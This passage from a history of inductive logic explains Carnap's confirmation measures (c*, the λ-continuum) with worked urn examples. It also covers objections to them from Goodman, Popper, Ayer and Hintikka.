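The other contributors to the symposium were less conciliatory. Donald C. Williams, a Harvard philosopher, attacked the frequency theory at length and wanted to return to Laplace's ratio of cases. His reasoning is easiest to follow in *The Ground of Induction*, the book he published two years later. Whatever the proportion of blue balls in a very large urn, at least 95 per cent of the possible samples of 2,500 balls match it to within two percentage points. Williams argued that if we have drawn one such sample and know nothing else relevant, the probability that it matches this closely is at least 95 per cent. The claim about possible samples is arithmetic, but applying it to the sample we drew requires a logical relation between a proportion and a single case. Williams thought that frequency theorists relied on this relation while denying that it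 existed.

Reichenbach replied to Williams in defence of the frequency theory, which he had been developing for a decade as a theory of every kind of probability. Ernest Nagel of Columbia University wrote on probability in inferences whose premisses do not guarantee their conclusion. He had already separated the two questions in a 1939 monograph, where he favoured frequencies for most scientific uses of "probability" and doubted that anyone could measure how well evidence supports a theory. One theory may have many favourable instances of a single kind and another fewer instances of several kinds, and Nagel saw no rule for weighing number against variety. He could therefore accept Carnap's distinction and still reject the metrical form of probability1, which was the form Carnap most wanted. In July 1945 Carnap read the manuscript of a further reply by Williams to the symposium.

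In 1955 Carnap concluded that both sides were "right in their positive theses, but wrong in their polemic remarks". Lehrer (1993), in *Carnap and Reichenbach on probability with Neurath the Winner*, agrees that the two accounts don't compete, since they interpret the same calculus differently. That is true of the definitions, but Reichenbach's main positive thesis was that frequencies are enough for every use of the word "probability", and Carnap had classed this thesis among the polemic remarks. Carnap was willing to leave probability2 entirely to Reichenbach's frequency account, but only if Reichenbach gave up that thesis.

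Carnap's division left Reichenbach the frequency concept, probability2, but even that was not quite Reichenbach's own. Reichenbach had defined probability as the limit of a frequency in an infinite sequence. Bas van Fraassen, in *Relative Frequencies*, holds that this definition "cannot be true". In an endless series of tosses, each toss makes up a proportion of the whole whose limit is zero, yet together the tosses make up all of it. Infinitely many zeros would then have to add up to one, which the usual mathematical theory forbids. Van Fraassen still agrees with Reichenbach that the statistical theories of physics make claims only about actual frequencies. The die in Carnap's example, destroyed before its first throw, has no actual frequency. By 1955 Carnap's probability2 had moved towards a physical disposition, which a strict frequency theorist would not have recognised.

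Keynes and Jeffreys gave up less. Carnap reported that both had considered the statistical concept and rejected it as unnecessary, which he thought went too far. But neither had denied that frequencies exist, or that scientists should count them and form hypotheses about them. They had only refused to call frequencies probabilities, and could have accepted that use of the word without changing a calculation. In return, Carnap defended their logical relation against the empiricists. He proposed to define the relation instead of asking anyone to perceive it, and published a first definition the same year.

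Neither of Carnap's concepts covers an actual person's degree of belief, which is what Ramsey and de Finetti meant by probability. Carnap regarded such belief as a subject for psychology, and thought that probability theorists who spoke of belief were speaking loosely about reasonable belief. Like Keynes, he held that if two people share all their evidence but differ in their confidence, at least one of them has made a mistake in logic.

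## 1945–1952: How Carnap calculated degrees of confirmation

Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, defined c(h, e) so that anyone could calculate it if h and e belong to a simple enough language. He published the proofs five years later in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. A sentence e entails h if h is true in every possible case in which e is true. Carnap wanted to measure how near e comes to entailing h when h is true in only some of those cases, so he had to list the cases and decide how much each one should count.

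### Sixteen possibilities for four balls

Suppose someone draws four balls from an urn, and each ball is either black or white. A state-description gives the colour of each ball in order, for example "black, white, black, black". There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 state-descriptions. A structure-description gives only the number of black balls, which can be anything from zero to four, so there are five structure-descriptions.

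Any statement about the colours is true in some of the sixteen state-descriptions and false in the rest. "Exactly one of the first three balls is white", for instance, is true in six. Carnap gave each state-description a positive weight, so that the sixteen weights add up to 1. The weight m of any other statement is the sum of the weights of the state-descriptions in which it is true. The degree of confirmation is then

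c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e).

This is the share of e's weight that falls on cases where h is also true. It is 1 if e entails h and 0 if e contradicts h. The formula is the ordinary one for conditional probability. One of Ramsey's bettors could use it with weights that express her own opinions, but Carnap needed weights he could defend without appealing to anyone's opinions.

The familiar theorems of probability, including Bayes' theorem, hold for every choice of positive weights. Carnap thought that the axioms of Keynes and Hosiasson-Lindenbaum yielded only theorems of this kind, and he considered the axioms useless in practice without additional rules.

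His first additional rule was symmetry, which requires equal weights for state-descriptions that differ only in which individual is which. "Black, white, black, black" must have the same weight as "white, black, black, black". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his argument from *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Suppose the evidence is that objects a and b have some property, and it includes nothing about c or d. It must support the prediction that c has the property exactly as strongly as the prediction that d does, because its logical relation to both predictions is the same. Deductive logic already treats names in this way, since a valid argument stays valid if one swaps the names throughout.

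After requiring symmetry, Carnap still had to decide how much weight to give each of the five structure-descriptions. The table compares two ways of doing so.

| Black balls | Number of state-descriptions | Equal weights: each state-description | c*: the structure-description as a whole | c*: each state-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 12/60 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 3/60 |
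| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 2/60 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 3/60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 12/60 |

### Why equal weights prevent learning

If all sixteen state-descriptions have the same weight, which seems the natural choice for someone who knows nothing, the colors of the first three balls don't affect the probability that the fourth is black. Suppose the first three are black, white and black. Two state-descriptions remain, one in which the fourth ball is black and one in which it is white. Each has weight 1/16, so the probability that the fourth ball is black is (1/16) / (2/16) = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 if the first three are all black. In Carnap's own example there are 101 individuals, and the probability that the last one has some property is 1/2 whether all of the other hundred have it or none do.

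Carnap held that a reasonable method must satisfy a principle of learning from experience. Other things being equal, an event is more probable the more often similar events have happened in similar circumstances. He found it remarkable that able philosophers had proposed a method that violates this principle, among them Charles Sanders Peirce in 1883, Wittgenstein in the *Tractatus*, and even Keynes in one chapter of the *Treatise*. The mistake is easy to make. Equal weights on state-descriptions are right for someone who is certain that a fair coin decided each ball's colour separately, because to her the first three colours are no guide to the fourth, but not for someone who knows nothing about how the urn was filled.

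### The measure c*

Carnap instead gave the five structure-descriptions equal weight, then divided each one's weight equally among its state-descriptions. He called the resulting weights m* and the degree of confirmation based on them c*. After black, white, black, the state-description with a fourth black ball has weight 3/60 and the one with a fourth white ball has 2/60, so the probability that the fourth ball is black is 3/5. After three black balls, the two weights are 12/60 and 3/60, and the probability is 4/5.

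The value rises because the more uniform state-descriptions have more weight. The single state-description with four black balls has a weight of 1/5, while the six with two balls of each colour have 1/30 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a bias towards uniformity, which Carnap offered in place of the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform. Because the bias is part of a definition, Carnap did not have to prove that the world is uniform, but the definition gives no assurance that it is, or that predictions made with c* will succeed.

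Carnap said he found the reasons for symmetry compelling, but not the reasons for giving structure-descriptions equal weights. He refused to justify equal weights by the principle of indifference, as a classical author would have, because structure-descriptions, unlike individuals, differ conspicuously in their logical features. He chose c* because it was simple and because he liked its consequences. In 1950 he still presented it as a concrete example of an inductive logic that somebody might later improve.

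### Predictions and the width of a property

For larger samples there is no need to list the state-descriptions. Suppose that s balls have appeared in a particular order, s1 of them black and s2 white. There are s + 1 structure-descriptions for s balls, and s!/(s1! × s2!) orders that contain s1 black ones, where s! stands for s × (s − 1) × … × 1. So the weight of this particular order is

m* = (s1! × s2!) / (s + 1)!.

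For black, white, black this is 2/24, or 5/60, in agreement with the table. It makes no difference whether the urn holds four balls or four thousand, because m* gives a statement about named individuals the same weight in every language that contains their names. If the next ball is black, s1 and s both increase by one. Dividing the new weight by the old gives the probability of a black ball,

(s1 + 1) / (s + 2).

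This is Laplace's rule of succession, which leads to a contradiction when applied to each of three colours separately. Carnap blamed the contradiction on the neglect of what he called width.

Suppose that the balls differ in size as well as colour. With the two predicates "black" and "large" there are four basic kinds of ball: large black, small black, large white and small white. In general, a language with p predicates has k = 2^p basic kinds, and every individual belongs to exactly one of them. The width w of a property is the number of basic kinds that it covers. "Black and large" has width 1, "black" has width 2, and "black or large" has width 3. If s1 of s observed individuals have a property of width w, the probability that the next one has it is

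c* = (s1 + w) / (s + k).

Before any observation, this is w/k, which is 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 for the three properties. Laplace's rule would give 1/2 for each.

The formula is a weighted average of w/k, which depends only on the language, and the observed frequency s1/s. Their weights are k/(s + k) and s/(s + k). The two count equally when there are as many observations as basic kinds, and with many more observations than kinds, the frequency almost entirely determines the result. Observed frequencies therefore enter Carnap's logical probability as part of the evidence.

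Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, works through an example with two individuals and two predicates, in which the first individual has one of the properties. To find the probability that the second individual has it too, Kaneko lists 16 state-descriptions, sorts them into 10 structure-descriptions, and adds up the weights to get 3/5. The formula saves this work, giving (1 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 3/5 in one line. With seven predicates, three individuals already have more than two million state-descriptions. If the language had only one predicate, the answer would have been 2/3, and critics soon objected that a degree of support should not depend on the choice of language.

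Carnap also used width to answer a question from Hosiasson-Lindenbaum. She had asked whether, when two things are known to be alike in some respects, learning that one has a further property makes it more probable that the other has it too. Everyone reasons this way, but she had not managed to prove it from her axioms. Suppose a ball is black and its size is unknown. The probability that it is large is 1/2. If another ball turns out to be black and large, the probability under c* rises to 2/3. In general, if w1 is the width of what the two things are known to share and w2 is the width of everything known about the better-known one, the probability rises from w2/w1 to (w2 + 1)/(w1 + 1). The increase is usually small, which Carnap thought was right for an argument from a single analogy.

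### From a known frequency to a single case

Direct inference is the step from a known frequency to a degree of belief about a single case. Suppose we know that exactly three of the four balls are black, but we don't know which three. Four state-descriptions fit this evidence, one for each possible position of the white ball. They have equal weights by symmetry, so let each weight be x. The first ball is black in three of the four, so the probability that it is black is 3x/4x = 3/4 for any value of x.

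The weight cancels, so the result holds for every symmetrical measure. Even the equal weights that prevent learning give 3/4 here. The same reasoning applies to samples. The first two balls are both black in two of the four state-descriptions, so the probability of that is 1/2. In general, if n1 of n individuals have a property and n2 lack it, the probability that a sample of s will contain s1 with the property and s2 without it is

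C(n1, s1) × C(n2, s2) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. Kaneko reconstructs the proof of this theorem. When the population is large, it follows that a large sample will probably match the population closely. Donald Williams had relied on a logical relation between a proportion and a single case, and in Carnap's system that relation follows from symmetry alone.

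Inference in the opposite direction, from a sample to a population, does depend on the weights. After draws of black, white and black, the probability that exactly three of the four balls are black is 3/5 according to c* and 1/2 if state-descriptions have equal weights. Carnap concluded that direct inference is closer to deduction than the other kinds of inductive inference.

The theorem assumes that the evidence contains the frequency and nothing else that bears on the individual. That is reasonable for balls in an urn, but a patient has an age, a medical history and other characteristics, and the frequency of recovery may be different among the people who share each one. A doctor can't work out from the theorem which frequency to use. The theorem also concerns the proportion in an actual, finite population, and a die that nobody ever throws has no such proportion.

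### Universal laws and the next instance

Suppose that a hundred balls have come out of an urn and all of them are black. How probable is it that every ball in the urn is black? If s black balls have appeared, c* gives the next ball a probability of (s + 1)/(s + 2) of being black. If it is black, the one after it has a probability of (s + 2)/(s + 3), and so on, up to N/(N + 1) for the last of N balls. Multiplying these fractions gives the probability of the law. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving

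c*(all N balls are black, given s black balls) = (s + 1) / (N + 1).

For three black balls out of four, this is 4/5, as before. For a hundred black balls, it is about 0.5 if the urn holds 200 balls, 0.1 if it holds a thousand, and 0.0001 if it holds a million. As N grows without limit, the value approaches 0, however large s is. In an infinite universe, a universal law therefore has a degree of confirmation of 0 on any finite number of observations. Its prior, 1/(N + 1), also approaches 0, and Bayes' theorem cannot turn a prior of 0 into a positive posterior.

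Carnap noted that Jeffreys had given the fraction (s + 1)/(N + 1) for laws in general. He thought this was a mistake, because a law that excludes more possibilities should be harder to confirm. With the predicates "swan" and "white", the law that all swans are white excludes one basic kind, the non-white swan, while the law that everything is white excludes two. After a hundred observations that fit both laws, in a universe of a thousand things, c* gives about 0.10 for the first law and 0.01 for the second.

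If one of the first hundred balls is white, the law about the whole urn is false, but the remaining balls could still all be black. In an urn of a thousand, the probability of this is about 0.01. It would be ten times higher if all of the first hundred had been black.

Scientists nevertheless speak of well-confirmed laws, and Carnap had to explain what they could mean. He imagined an engineer building a bridge who calls the laws of mechanics very reliable. On Carnap's account, the engineer means that this bridge will not be an exception to the laws, and isn't offering to bet that they have no exception anywhere in space and time. Carnap therefore defined the instance confirmation of a law as the probability that one new individual will conform to it. After a hundred black balls, this probability is 101/102, or about 0.99, whatever the size of the universe.

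For laws such as "all swans are white" he added a second measure, the probability that the next swan will be white. The two measures can differ widely. If someone has examined a hundred things and none was a swan, the probability that the next thing will conform to the law is still about 0.99, mainly because it will probably not be a swan either. But if the next thing is a swan, the probability that it is white is only 1/2. If all hundred had been white swans, this probability would be 101/102. Carnap thought the second measure was closer to what people mean by a law's reliability.

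Carnap concluded that predictions do not require laws. In the traditional account, a person infers from many white swans that all swans are white, and from this law that the next swan will be white. The first step fails if the law has a probability of 0. With c*, she can reason directly from the observed swans to the next one. Carnap still thought that scientists should print laws in their books, as efficient tools for finding predictions.

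This works for the next bridge but less well for many bridges. Carnap supposed that the engineer might have in mind all the bridges he will ever build, or even all those anyone will build in the next thousand years. After a hundred successes, c* gives a probability of about 0.91 that the next ten bridges will all succeed, 0.50 for the next hundred, and 0.09 for the next thousand. Instance confirmation also cannot show whether a law is true. If 999 of a thousand observed swans are white and one is black, the law that all swans are white is false, but the probability that the next swan is white is still 0.998. Later logicians looked for measures that give laws a positive probability.

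Carnap also answered Nagel's doubt about weighing the number of instances against their variety, using figures for Nagel's own example. One scientist tests a law on a hundred specimens, fifty from each of two kinds, and another tests it on two hundred, 198 of one kind and two of the other. The smaller but more varied sample gives the law a value more than four times as high. A simple calculation agrees with this if we assume that the choice of specimens is not itself evidence about the law, and that c* initially treats success and failure alike within each kind. Then n successes in one kind multiply the law's value by n + 1, so the factor is 51 × 51 = 2,601 for the balanced sample and 199 × 3 = 597 for the other.

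### Total evidence, Ayer's question and Good's answer

If the first three balls are black, white and black, c* gives the prediction that the fourth ball will be black a value of 3/5. Given only that the first ball is black, the value is 2/3, and given only that the second is white, it is 1/3. All three statements are logical truths, and they do not conflict because each refers to different evidence, but someone betting on the fourth ball needs a single value.

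Carnap answered with the requirement of total evidence, under which a person should use the value given all her relevant evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded it as a rule of method rather than a theorem of inductive logic. He also thought that people usually take it for granted. For example, a juror who says the defendant is very probably innocent means that this is very probable given everything presented at the trial and the juror's relevant general knowledge.

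In 1957 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer asked what reason there could be for obeying the rule. A gambler who has seen all three balls but bets on the evidence of the first alone still relies on a correct statement, that c* is 2/3 on that evidence, so it is unclear what he has done wrong. Ayer also could not see why, on the logical view, anyone should collect more evidence, since the statements this would make usable are no truer than the ones already available.

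The logical view does seem to invite the question, because Carnap (1953) insisted in *Inductive Logic and Science* that a statement of degree of confirmation holds even if the speaker does not know the evidence to be true, or knows it to be false. The statement's correctness therefore cannot be a reason for choosing that evidence. The textbook chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability* quotes a related complaint from the philosopher Max Black, who asked how truths that owe nothing to experience could help anyone to anticipate the unknown. Carnap's earlier answer, that logic guides people only in combination with observations, does not help with Ayer's gambler, who is also using an observed fact.

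The British statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in 1967 with an argument about decisions. Suppose that someone who uses c* is offered a bet on the second ball, which she may decline. She wins £1 if the ball is black and loses £1 if it is white. If she decides before seeing the first ball, the probability of black is 1/2 and the bet is worth nothing to her. Now suppose that she can look at the first ball for free. The probability that it is black is 1/2. If it is, the probability that the second is black rises to 2/3, and the bet is worth 2/3 − 1/3 of a pound, or about 33p. If the first ball is white, she declines and loses nothing. Her expected gain from looking is therefore about 17p.

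Good proved that this holds generally. After looking at the evidence, a person can still make any choice that was open to her before, and she can also fit her choice to what she has seen. Free evidence therefore never lowers the expected value of her decision, and raises it whenever some possible result would lead her to choose better. A similar argument counts against ignoring evidence she already has.

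This is a good answer to Ayer, but it does not come from inductive logic alone. It assumes that people should choose the action with the highest expected value, and that they will keep using the same measure after they look. It also does not guarantee success on any particular occasion, since the first ball may be black and the second white. The value of looking also depends on the measure. For someone who gives equal weight to all state-descriptions, the probability of black stays at 1/2 whatever she sees, so by her own calculation looking has no value, and Good's theorem gives her no reason to change her weights.

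### The continuum of 1952

Carnap soon found that c* was only one of infinitely many consistent methods that allow learning from experience. He described a whole family of them in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952). If si of s observed individuals belong to basic kind i, the probability that the next one does is

(si + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ is a number from 0 to infinity. David Lewis gives a helpful way of reading the formula in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). One adds to the real sample a fictitious sample of λ individuals, divided equally among the k kinds, and takes the frequency in the two samples together. The larger the fictitious sample, the more real observations it takes to outweigh it. The table gives the probability of success on the next trial when there are two kinds of result, success and failure.

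| λ | After 8 successes in 10 trials | After 80 successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| infinity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Several older methods are special cases of this formula. With λ = 0, it is Reichenbach's straight rule. An infinite λ gives equal weights to state-descriptions and prevents learning. Setting λ equal to k gives c*, which is the row for λ = 2 in the table. For a property that covers w basic kinds, λw/k replaces λ/k.

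Symmetry alone does not give this formula when there are more than two kinds, so Carnap also assumed that the probability of a kind depends only on how many of its members have appeared and on the size of the sample. *Logical (Conditional) Probability* traces the assumption to the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson. If four of ten balls drawn are blue, the next ball must have the same probability of being blue whether the other six are all red or three are red and three yellow. The assumption is convenient, but a person might reasonably think that the sample with three colors came from a more varied urn and expect fewer repetitions.

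### Which value of λ predicts best?

Carnap compared the methods by how far their estimates would be from the truth. Holm (2009) sets out the derivation in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*. Suppose the true frequencies of the k kinds in a very large population are r1, r2, …, rk. A person draws s individuals at random and estimates ri as (si + λ/k)/(s + λ).

Her estimate can go wrong in two ways. The fictitious sample pulls it towards 1/k, which gives an average error of λ(1/k − ri)/(s + λ). It also varies from one random sample to another, with a variance of s × ri(1 − ri)/(s + λ)². The expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance:

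[λ²(ri − 1/k)² + s × ri(1 − ri)] / (s + λ)².

Let R be the sum of the squared frequencies, r1² + r2² + … + rk². Adding up the errors for all k kinds gives

[λ²(R − 1/k) + s(1 − R)] / (s + λ)².

A larger λ reduces the random variation but increases the pull towards 1/k. To find the best compromise, one differentiates with respect to λ and sets the result equal to 0. The size of the sample drops out, and the best value is

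λ = (1 − R) / (R − 1/k).

For two kinds with frequencies 0.8 and 0.2, R is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the best λ is 0.32/0.18, or about 1.8. For frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, the best λ is 24. If all individuals are of one kind, the best λ is 0, and if the two kinds are equally common, it is infinite. The next table gives the expected squared error of the estimate for either kind in samples of ten.

| λ | True frequencies 0.8 and 0.2 | True frequencies 0.5 and 0.5 |
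|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0160 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.0136 | 0.0174 |
| 10 | 0.0265 | 0.0063 |
| infinity | 0.0900 | 0 |

With frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, c* does almost as well as any method can. When the frequencies are equal, the method that ignores all evidence makes no error, because its initial estimate is correct. Choosing the best λ requires knowing R, which depends on the frequencies being estimated. Holm observes that this test cannot rule out even the method that ignores all evidence, since nobody knows in advance that the kinds are not equally common.

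She might try to estimate the best λ from her sample. Lewis examined a careful version of this idea, in which one uses an inductive method to estimate the accuracy of every method, including itself. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He argued that nobody should trust a method that fails this test, just as nobody should rely wholly on a consumer magazine that recommends a rival magazine instead. Using Carnap's measure of error, Lewis proved that exactly one value of λ passes for any given sample, but that value is 0 whenever the sample is empty or all of one kind. After one black ball, the only immodest method would make it certain that the next is black. Lewis thought this absurd and preferred to look for another measure of error. According to Holm, Stephen Spielman concluded in 1972 that every inductive method is immodest, which would mean that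 the test excludes none of them. Holm also reports that Lewis later attributed the difference between their results to an approximation in Carnap's formula for the error.

Holm also considers assigning probabilities to the different values of λ and updating them on the evidence. The calculation shows that this is equivalent to starting from one combined prior, so the person has to choose that prior instead of λ.

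Carnap accepted in 1950 that, for any two inductive methods, there are possible worlds in which the first does better. In 1952, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he described a method as an instrument that its user may exchange for another, as she would replace a car that no longer satisfied her. He later came to prefer a more principled choice, based on a theoretical framework the user has already adopted, though he did not reject choosing a method in light of particular experiences. Two people using the continuum who have both seen eight successes in ten trials can disagree about the next trial without either making a logical mistake, because λ = 2 gives success a probability of 0.75 and λ = 10 gives it 0.65.

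## 1946–1968: Objections to a logical measure of confirmation

Two people who use different finite values of λ will at least come closer to agreement as their shared sample grows. Over the next two decades, critics focused less on λ than on the assumptions shared by every method in Carnap's continuum, beginning with the list of predicates.

### Goodman's marbles

In *A Query on Confirmation*, the American philosopher Goodman (1946) imagined someone drawing one marble a day from a bowl for the ninety-nine days up to and including VE Day (the end of the war in Europe, in May 1945). Every marble drawn is red. c* gives a probability of 100/101 that the next marble will be red, about what anyone would expect. Goodman then defined a new predicate, S. A marble drawn by VE Day is S if it is red, and a marble drawn later is S if it is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are therefore S as well as red.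 If S is the basic predicate of the language, the same formula gives a probability of 100/101 that the next marble will be S, that is, not red.

Goodman gave the example its famous form in a 1955 book. Emeralds examined before a certain date are "grue" if they are green, and all others are grue if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support incompatible predictions about the next one. The example does not depend on a date, since Goodman had pointed out in 1946 that S could just as well mean "is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100".

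Carnap required the basic predicates of a language to be logically independent, so "red" and S could not both be basic. Goodman thought this was little help, because a language with S instead of "red" also meets the requirement. Width doesn't distinguish the two predicates either, since every basic predicate has the same width.

Suppose there are only four balls, and S means "red" for the first three and "not red" for the fourth. Someone who calculates c* with S as her basic predicate gives the sequence red, red, red, white a weight of 1/5, because all four balls are S. She gives red, red, white, red only 1/30, because two balls are S and two are not. Both sequences contain three red balls and one white, so her unequal weights break the rule of symmetry for colour, the one rule for which Carnap found the reasons compelling. But she can make the same complaint about him. He gives red, red,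 red, red a weight of 1/5 and red, red, white, white a weight of 1/30, although both sequences contain exactly three balls that are S. So whether a measure treats individuals alike depends on the predicates used to compare them.

Carnap replied in 1947 by restricting the basic predicates to purely qualitative ones, which one can explain without mentioning any particular thing, time or place. "Red" passes this test and S fails it. Goodman answered, most fully in the 1955 book, that the result of the test depends on which predicates one starts with. For someone who learned S first, a marble is red if it is S and drawn by VE Day, or not S and drawn later, so for her the definition of "red" mentions a date.

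The two predicates still differ, because a person holding a marble without a calendar can tell whether it is red but not whether it is S. That seems a good reason to prefer "red", but it depends on human eyesight and doesn't follow from the content of the hypothesis and the evidence. Carnap never dropped the restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in his philosophy of induction, Goodman's puzzle concerns the pragmatic question of which language to adopt before induction starts. Other theories face the same choice. Reichenbach's straight rule, for example, makes it certain that the next marble will be red or certain that it won't be, depending on which predicate it is applied to. The choice is a bigger problem for Carnap's theory, because he had wanted the degree of support to depend on logic alone.

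Goodman's paper contains a second, less famous example, which came from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, anyone who has noticed the pattern is confident that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red. If each toss counts as an individual, c* gives this prediction a probability of 65/98 × 66/99 × 33/100, or about 0.15. If each group of three tosses counts as an individual, all thirty-two groups have had the same pattern, and c* gives the same prediction a probability of 33/34, or about 0.97.

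Goodman thought it would be fatal to reply that the first description left out the order of the tosses and that the evidence should include everything observed. If the ninety-six tosses had shown no pattern, one could describe the whole run as a single individual with a very complicated property, and c* would give a probability of 2/3 that the next ninety-six tosses would repeat it exactly. And if the description included the date of each toss, no repetition would be possible.

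### Adding an irrelevant word

The choice of language matters even with ordinary predicates. Suppose that three balls drawn from an urn are all black. In a language whose only basic predicate is "black", c* gives the fourth ball a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5 of being black. If we add the predicate "large", the probability falls to (3 + 2)/(3 + 4) = 5/7, even though nobody has measured the balls or asked about their size. This is because there are now four basic kinds of ball instead of two, and "black" covers two of them. Each further predicate lowers the probability again.

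| Basic predicates | Basic kinds | Kinds that are black | Probability that the fourth ball is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 515/1,027 ≈ 0.50 |

In a language with ten predicates, observing three black balls barely changes the probability that the fourth is black. This is because c* sets λ, the size of the fictitious sample weighed against the real observations, equal to the number of basic kinds, which doubles with every new predicate.

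Carnap knew in 1950 that the degree of confirmation depended on the language as well as the evidence. His first remedy was to require the basic predicates to be complete, meaning that they express every qualitative respect in which things can differ. If there is only one complete language, a hypothesis has only one degree of confirmation on given evidence. But nobody knows how many such respects there are, so nobody could calculate c* for an actual urn. If the number is large, the table shows that people using c* would learn very slowly.

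Carnap later found a better answer. *Logical (Conditional) Probability* lists among his later axioms one that requires c(h, e) to stay the same when the language gains new families of predicates. A family is a set, such as the colours, of which each thing has exactly one. The axiom rules out c*, but other methods in the continuum can satisfy it. If λ is always 2, whatever the number of kinds, the probability that the fourth ball is black is (3 + 2 × 1/2)/(3 + 2) in the language without "large" and (3 + 2 × 2/4)/(3 + 2) in the language with it, both of which equal 4/5.

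A fixed λ thus keeps irrelevant additions from changing the result, but dividing a family more finely still changes it. If someone replaces "not black" with "white" and "red" and treats the three colours alike, as in the old puzzle of the urn, black starts at 1/3 instead of 1/2, and after three black balls its probability is (3 + 2/3)/5, or about 0.73. The axiom also gives no reason for setting λ to 2.

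To accommodate this, the philosopher Branden Fitelson proposes in *Inductive Logic* that degree of support should be a relation among a hypothesis, some evidence and a chosen probability model. He compares the model to a frame of reference in special relativity. An object has a velocity only relative to a frame, but once a physicist has chosen the frame, the velocity is objective. On his proposal, choosing the model is not part of inductive logic, just as choosing a language is not part of deductive logic.

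The proposal keeps the calculations objective, but the comparison with frames of reference makes it look better than it is. Two physicists who use different frames can translate each other's velocities and will agree about whether two objects collide. People who give the fourth ball probabilities of 4/5 and 5/7 have different expectations about the same ball and would accept different bets on it, and no translation removes that difference.

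### Popper's die

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who taught in London, raised a different kind of objection in the 1950s. Someone throws a fair die out of sight. The probability of a six is 1/6, and that of some other number is 5/6. A reliable witness then reports that the number is even, which raises the probability of a six to 1/3 and lowers that of another number to 2/3. The report counts in favour of "six" and against "not six". Yet "not six" is still twice as probable as "six", so if degree of confirmation is the probability of the hypothesis on the evidence, the report confirms "not six" more highly. Popper concluded that degree of confirmation was not a probability.

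Fitelson gives an example in which the evidence is irrelevant to the hypothesis. Fred Fox, a man, has taken birth control pills for a year and is not pregnant. The probability that he is not pregnant, given that he took the pills, is extremely high, but it would be just as high if he had not taken them.

Carnap accepted the point in the preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, in 1962, and distinguished two concepts of confirmation. The first is firmness, the probability of a hypothesis on the evidence, which c measured. The second is increase in firmness, which people often mean when they say that an observation confirms a theory. The simplest measure of the increase is the new probability minus the old, which is +1/6 for "six" and −1/6 for "not six".

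The difference is a poor measure if confirmation is supposed to be a weaker form of entailment. If the witness reports a six, it follows that the number is even and also that it is not a one. Both conclusions are now certain, but the difference is 1/2 in the first case and only 1/6 in the second, because "not a one" was already probable. In 1952 John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim had published a measure without this fault:

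[p(e|h) − p(e|not-h)] / [p(e|h) + p(e|not-h)].

The measure is 1 when e entails h, −1 when e contradicts h, and 0 when e makes no difference to the probability of h. In Popper's case, an even number is certain if the die shows a six and has a probability of 2/5 if it does not, so the formula gives (1 − 2/5)/(1 + 2/5) = 3/7 for "six" and −3/7 for "not six". Fitelson is puzzled that Carnap, who knew of this measure, did not mention it in 1962 and suggested one that does not give entailment the maximum value.

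Popper was right to object to the word "confirmation". Carnap had explained c as how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, but c can be high even when the evidence gives no support. The objection did not require changing any of Carnap's theorems, though. Firmness, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, is still the right quantity for guiding action, which was the purpose he cared about most. Someone who is offered an even bet on whether a fair die shows a six should still bet against it after learning that the number is even, because the probability of a six is then only one third.

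Popper made the more ambitious claim that science does not aim at probable theories. The statement that all planets move in ellipses entails that Mars does, so it cannot be more probable than the statement about Mars on any evidence. In general, the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. If scientists wanted high probability above all, they would say as little as possible, and a tautology would be their best result. Popper held that they instead look for bold theories that rule out a great deal, try hard to refute them, and value those that survive. He called a theory's record in such tests its corroboration.

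Carnap did not tell scientists to adopt whichever theory is most probable, although this argument would be a strong one against such a rule. He thought a rational person should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of simply accepting or rejecting them, and should act by weighing those probabilities against what is at stake. A scientist who wants an informative theory may still need to know how safely she can rely on it given the evidence. The argument does show that she cannot use c alone to decide which theory is worth working on.

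Popper also maintained that a universal law has a probability of zero in an infinite universe, whatever the evidence, and Carnap's measure gave the same result. If so, probability cannot distinguish a law that has passed a thousand tests from one that an experiment has refuted, since both have a probability of zero.

### Hintikka's weight for universal laws

Carnap got around the zero probability that his system gave laws in an infinite universe by measuring a law's reliability by its next instance. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka instead gave laws a positive probability. In "A Two-Dimensional Continuum of Inductive Methods" (1966), he started from statements he called constituents, which specify which basic kinds of thing exist but not how many there are of each. With the single predicate "black" there are three constituents: everything is black, nothing is black, or things of both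 sorts exist. A law is a claim that some kinds are empty, so giving each constituent a positive prior gives every law one too. Within a constituent, Hintikka distributed the probability over individuals much as Carnap had.

A simplified case shows how evidence then works on a law. Suppose that "all balls are black" has a prior of 1/2, and that the other half is spread over the possible sequences as c* spreads it. Ten balls come out of an endless urn, all black. If the law is true, this was certain to happen. Otherwise, its probability is what c* gives to ten black balls in a row,

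1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

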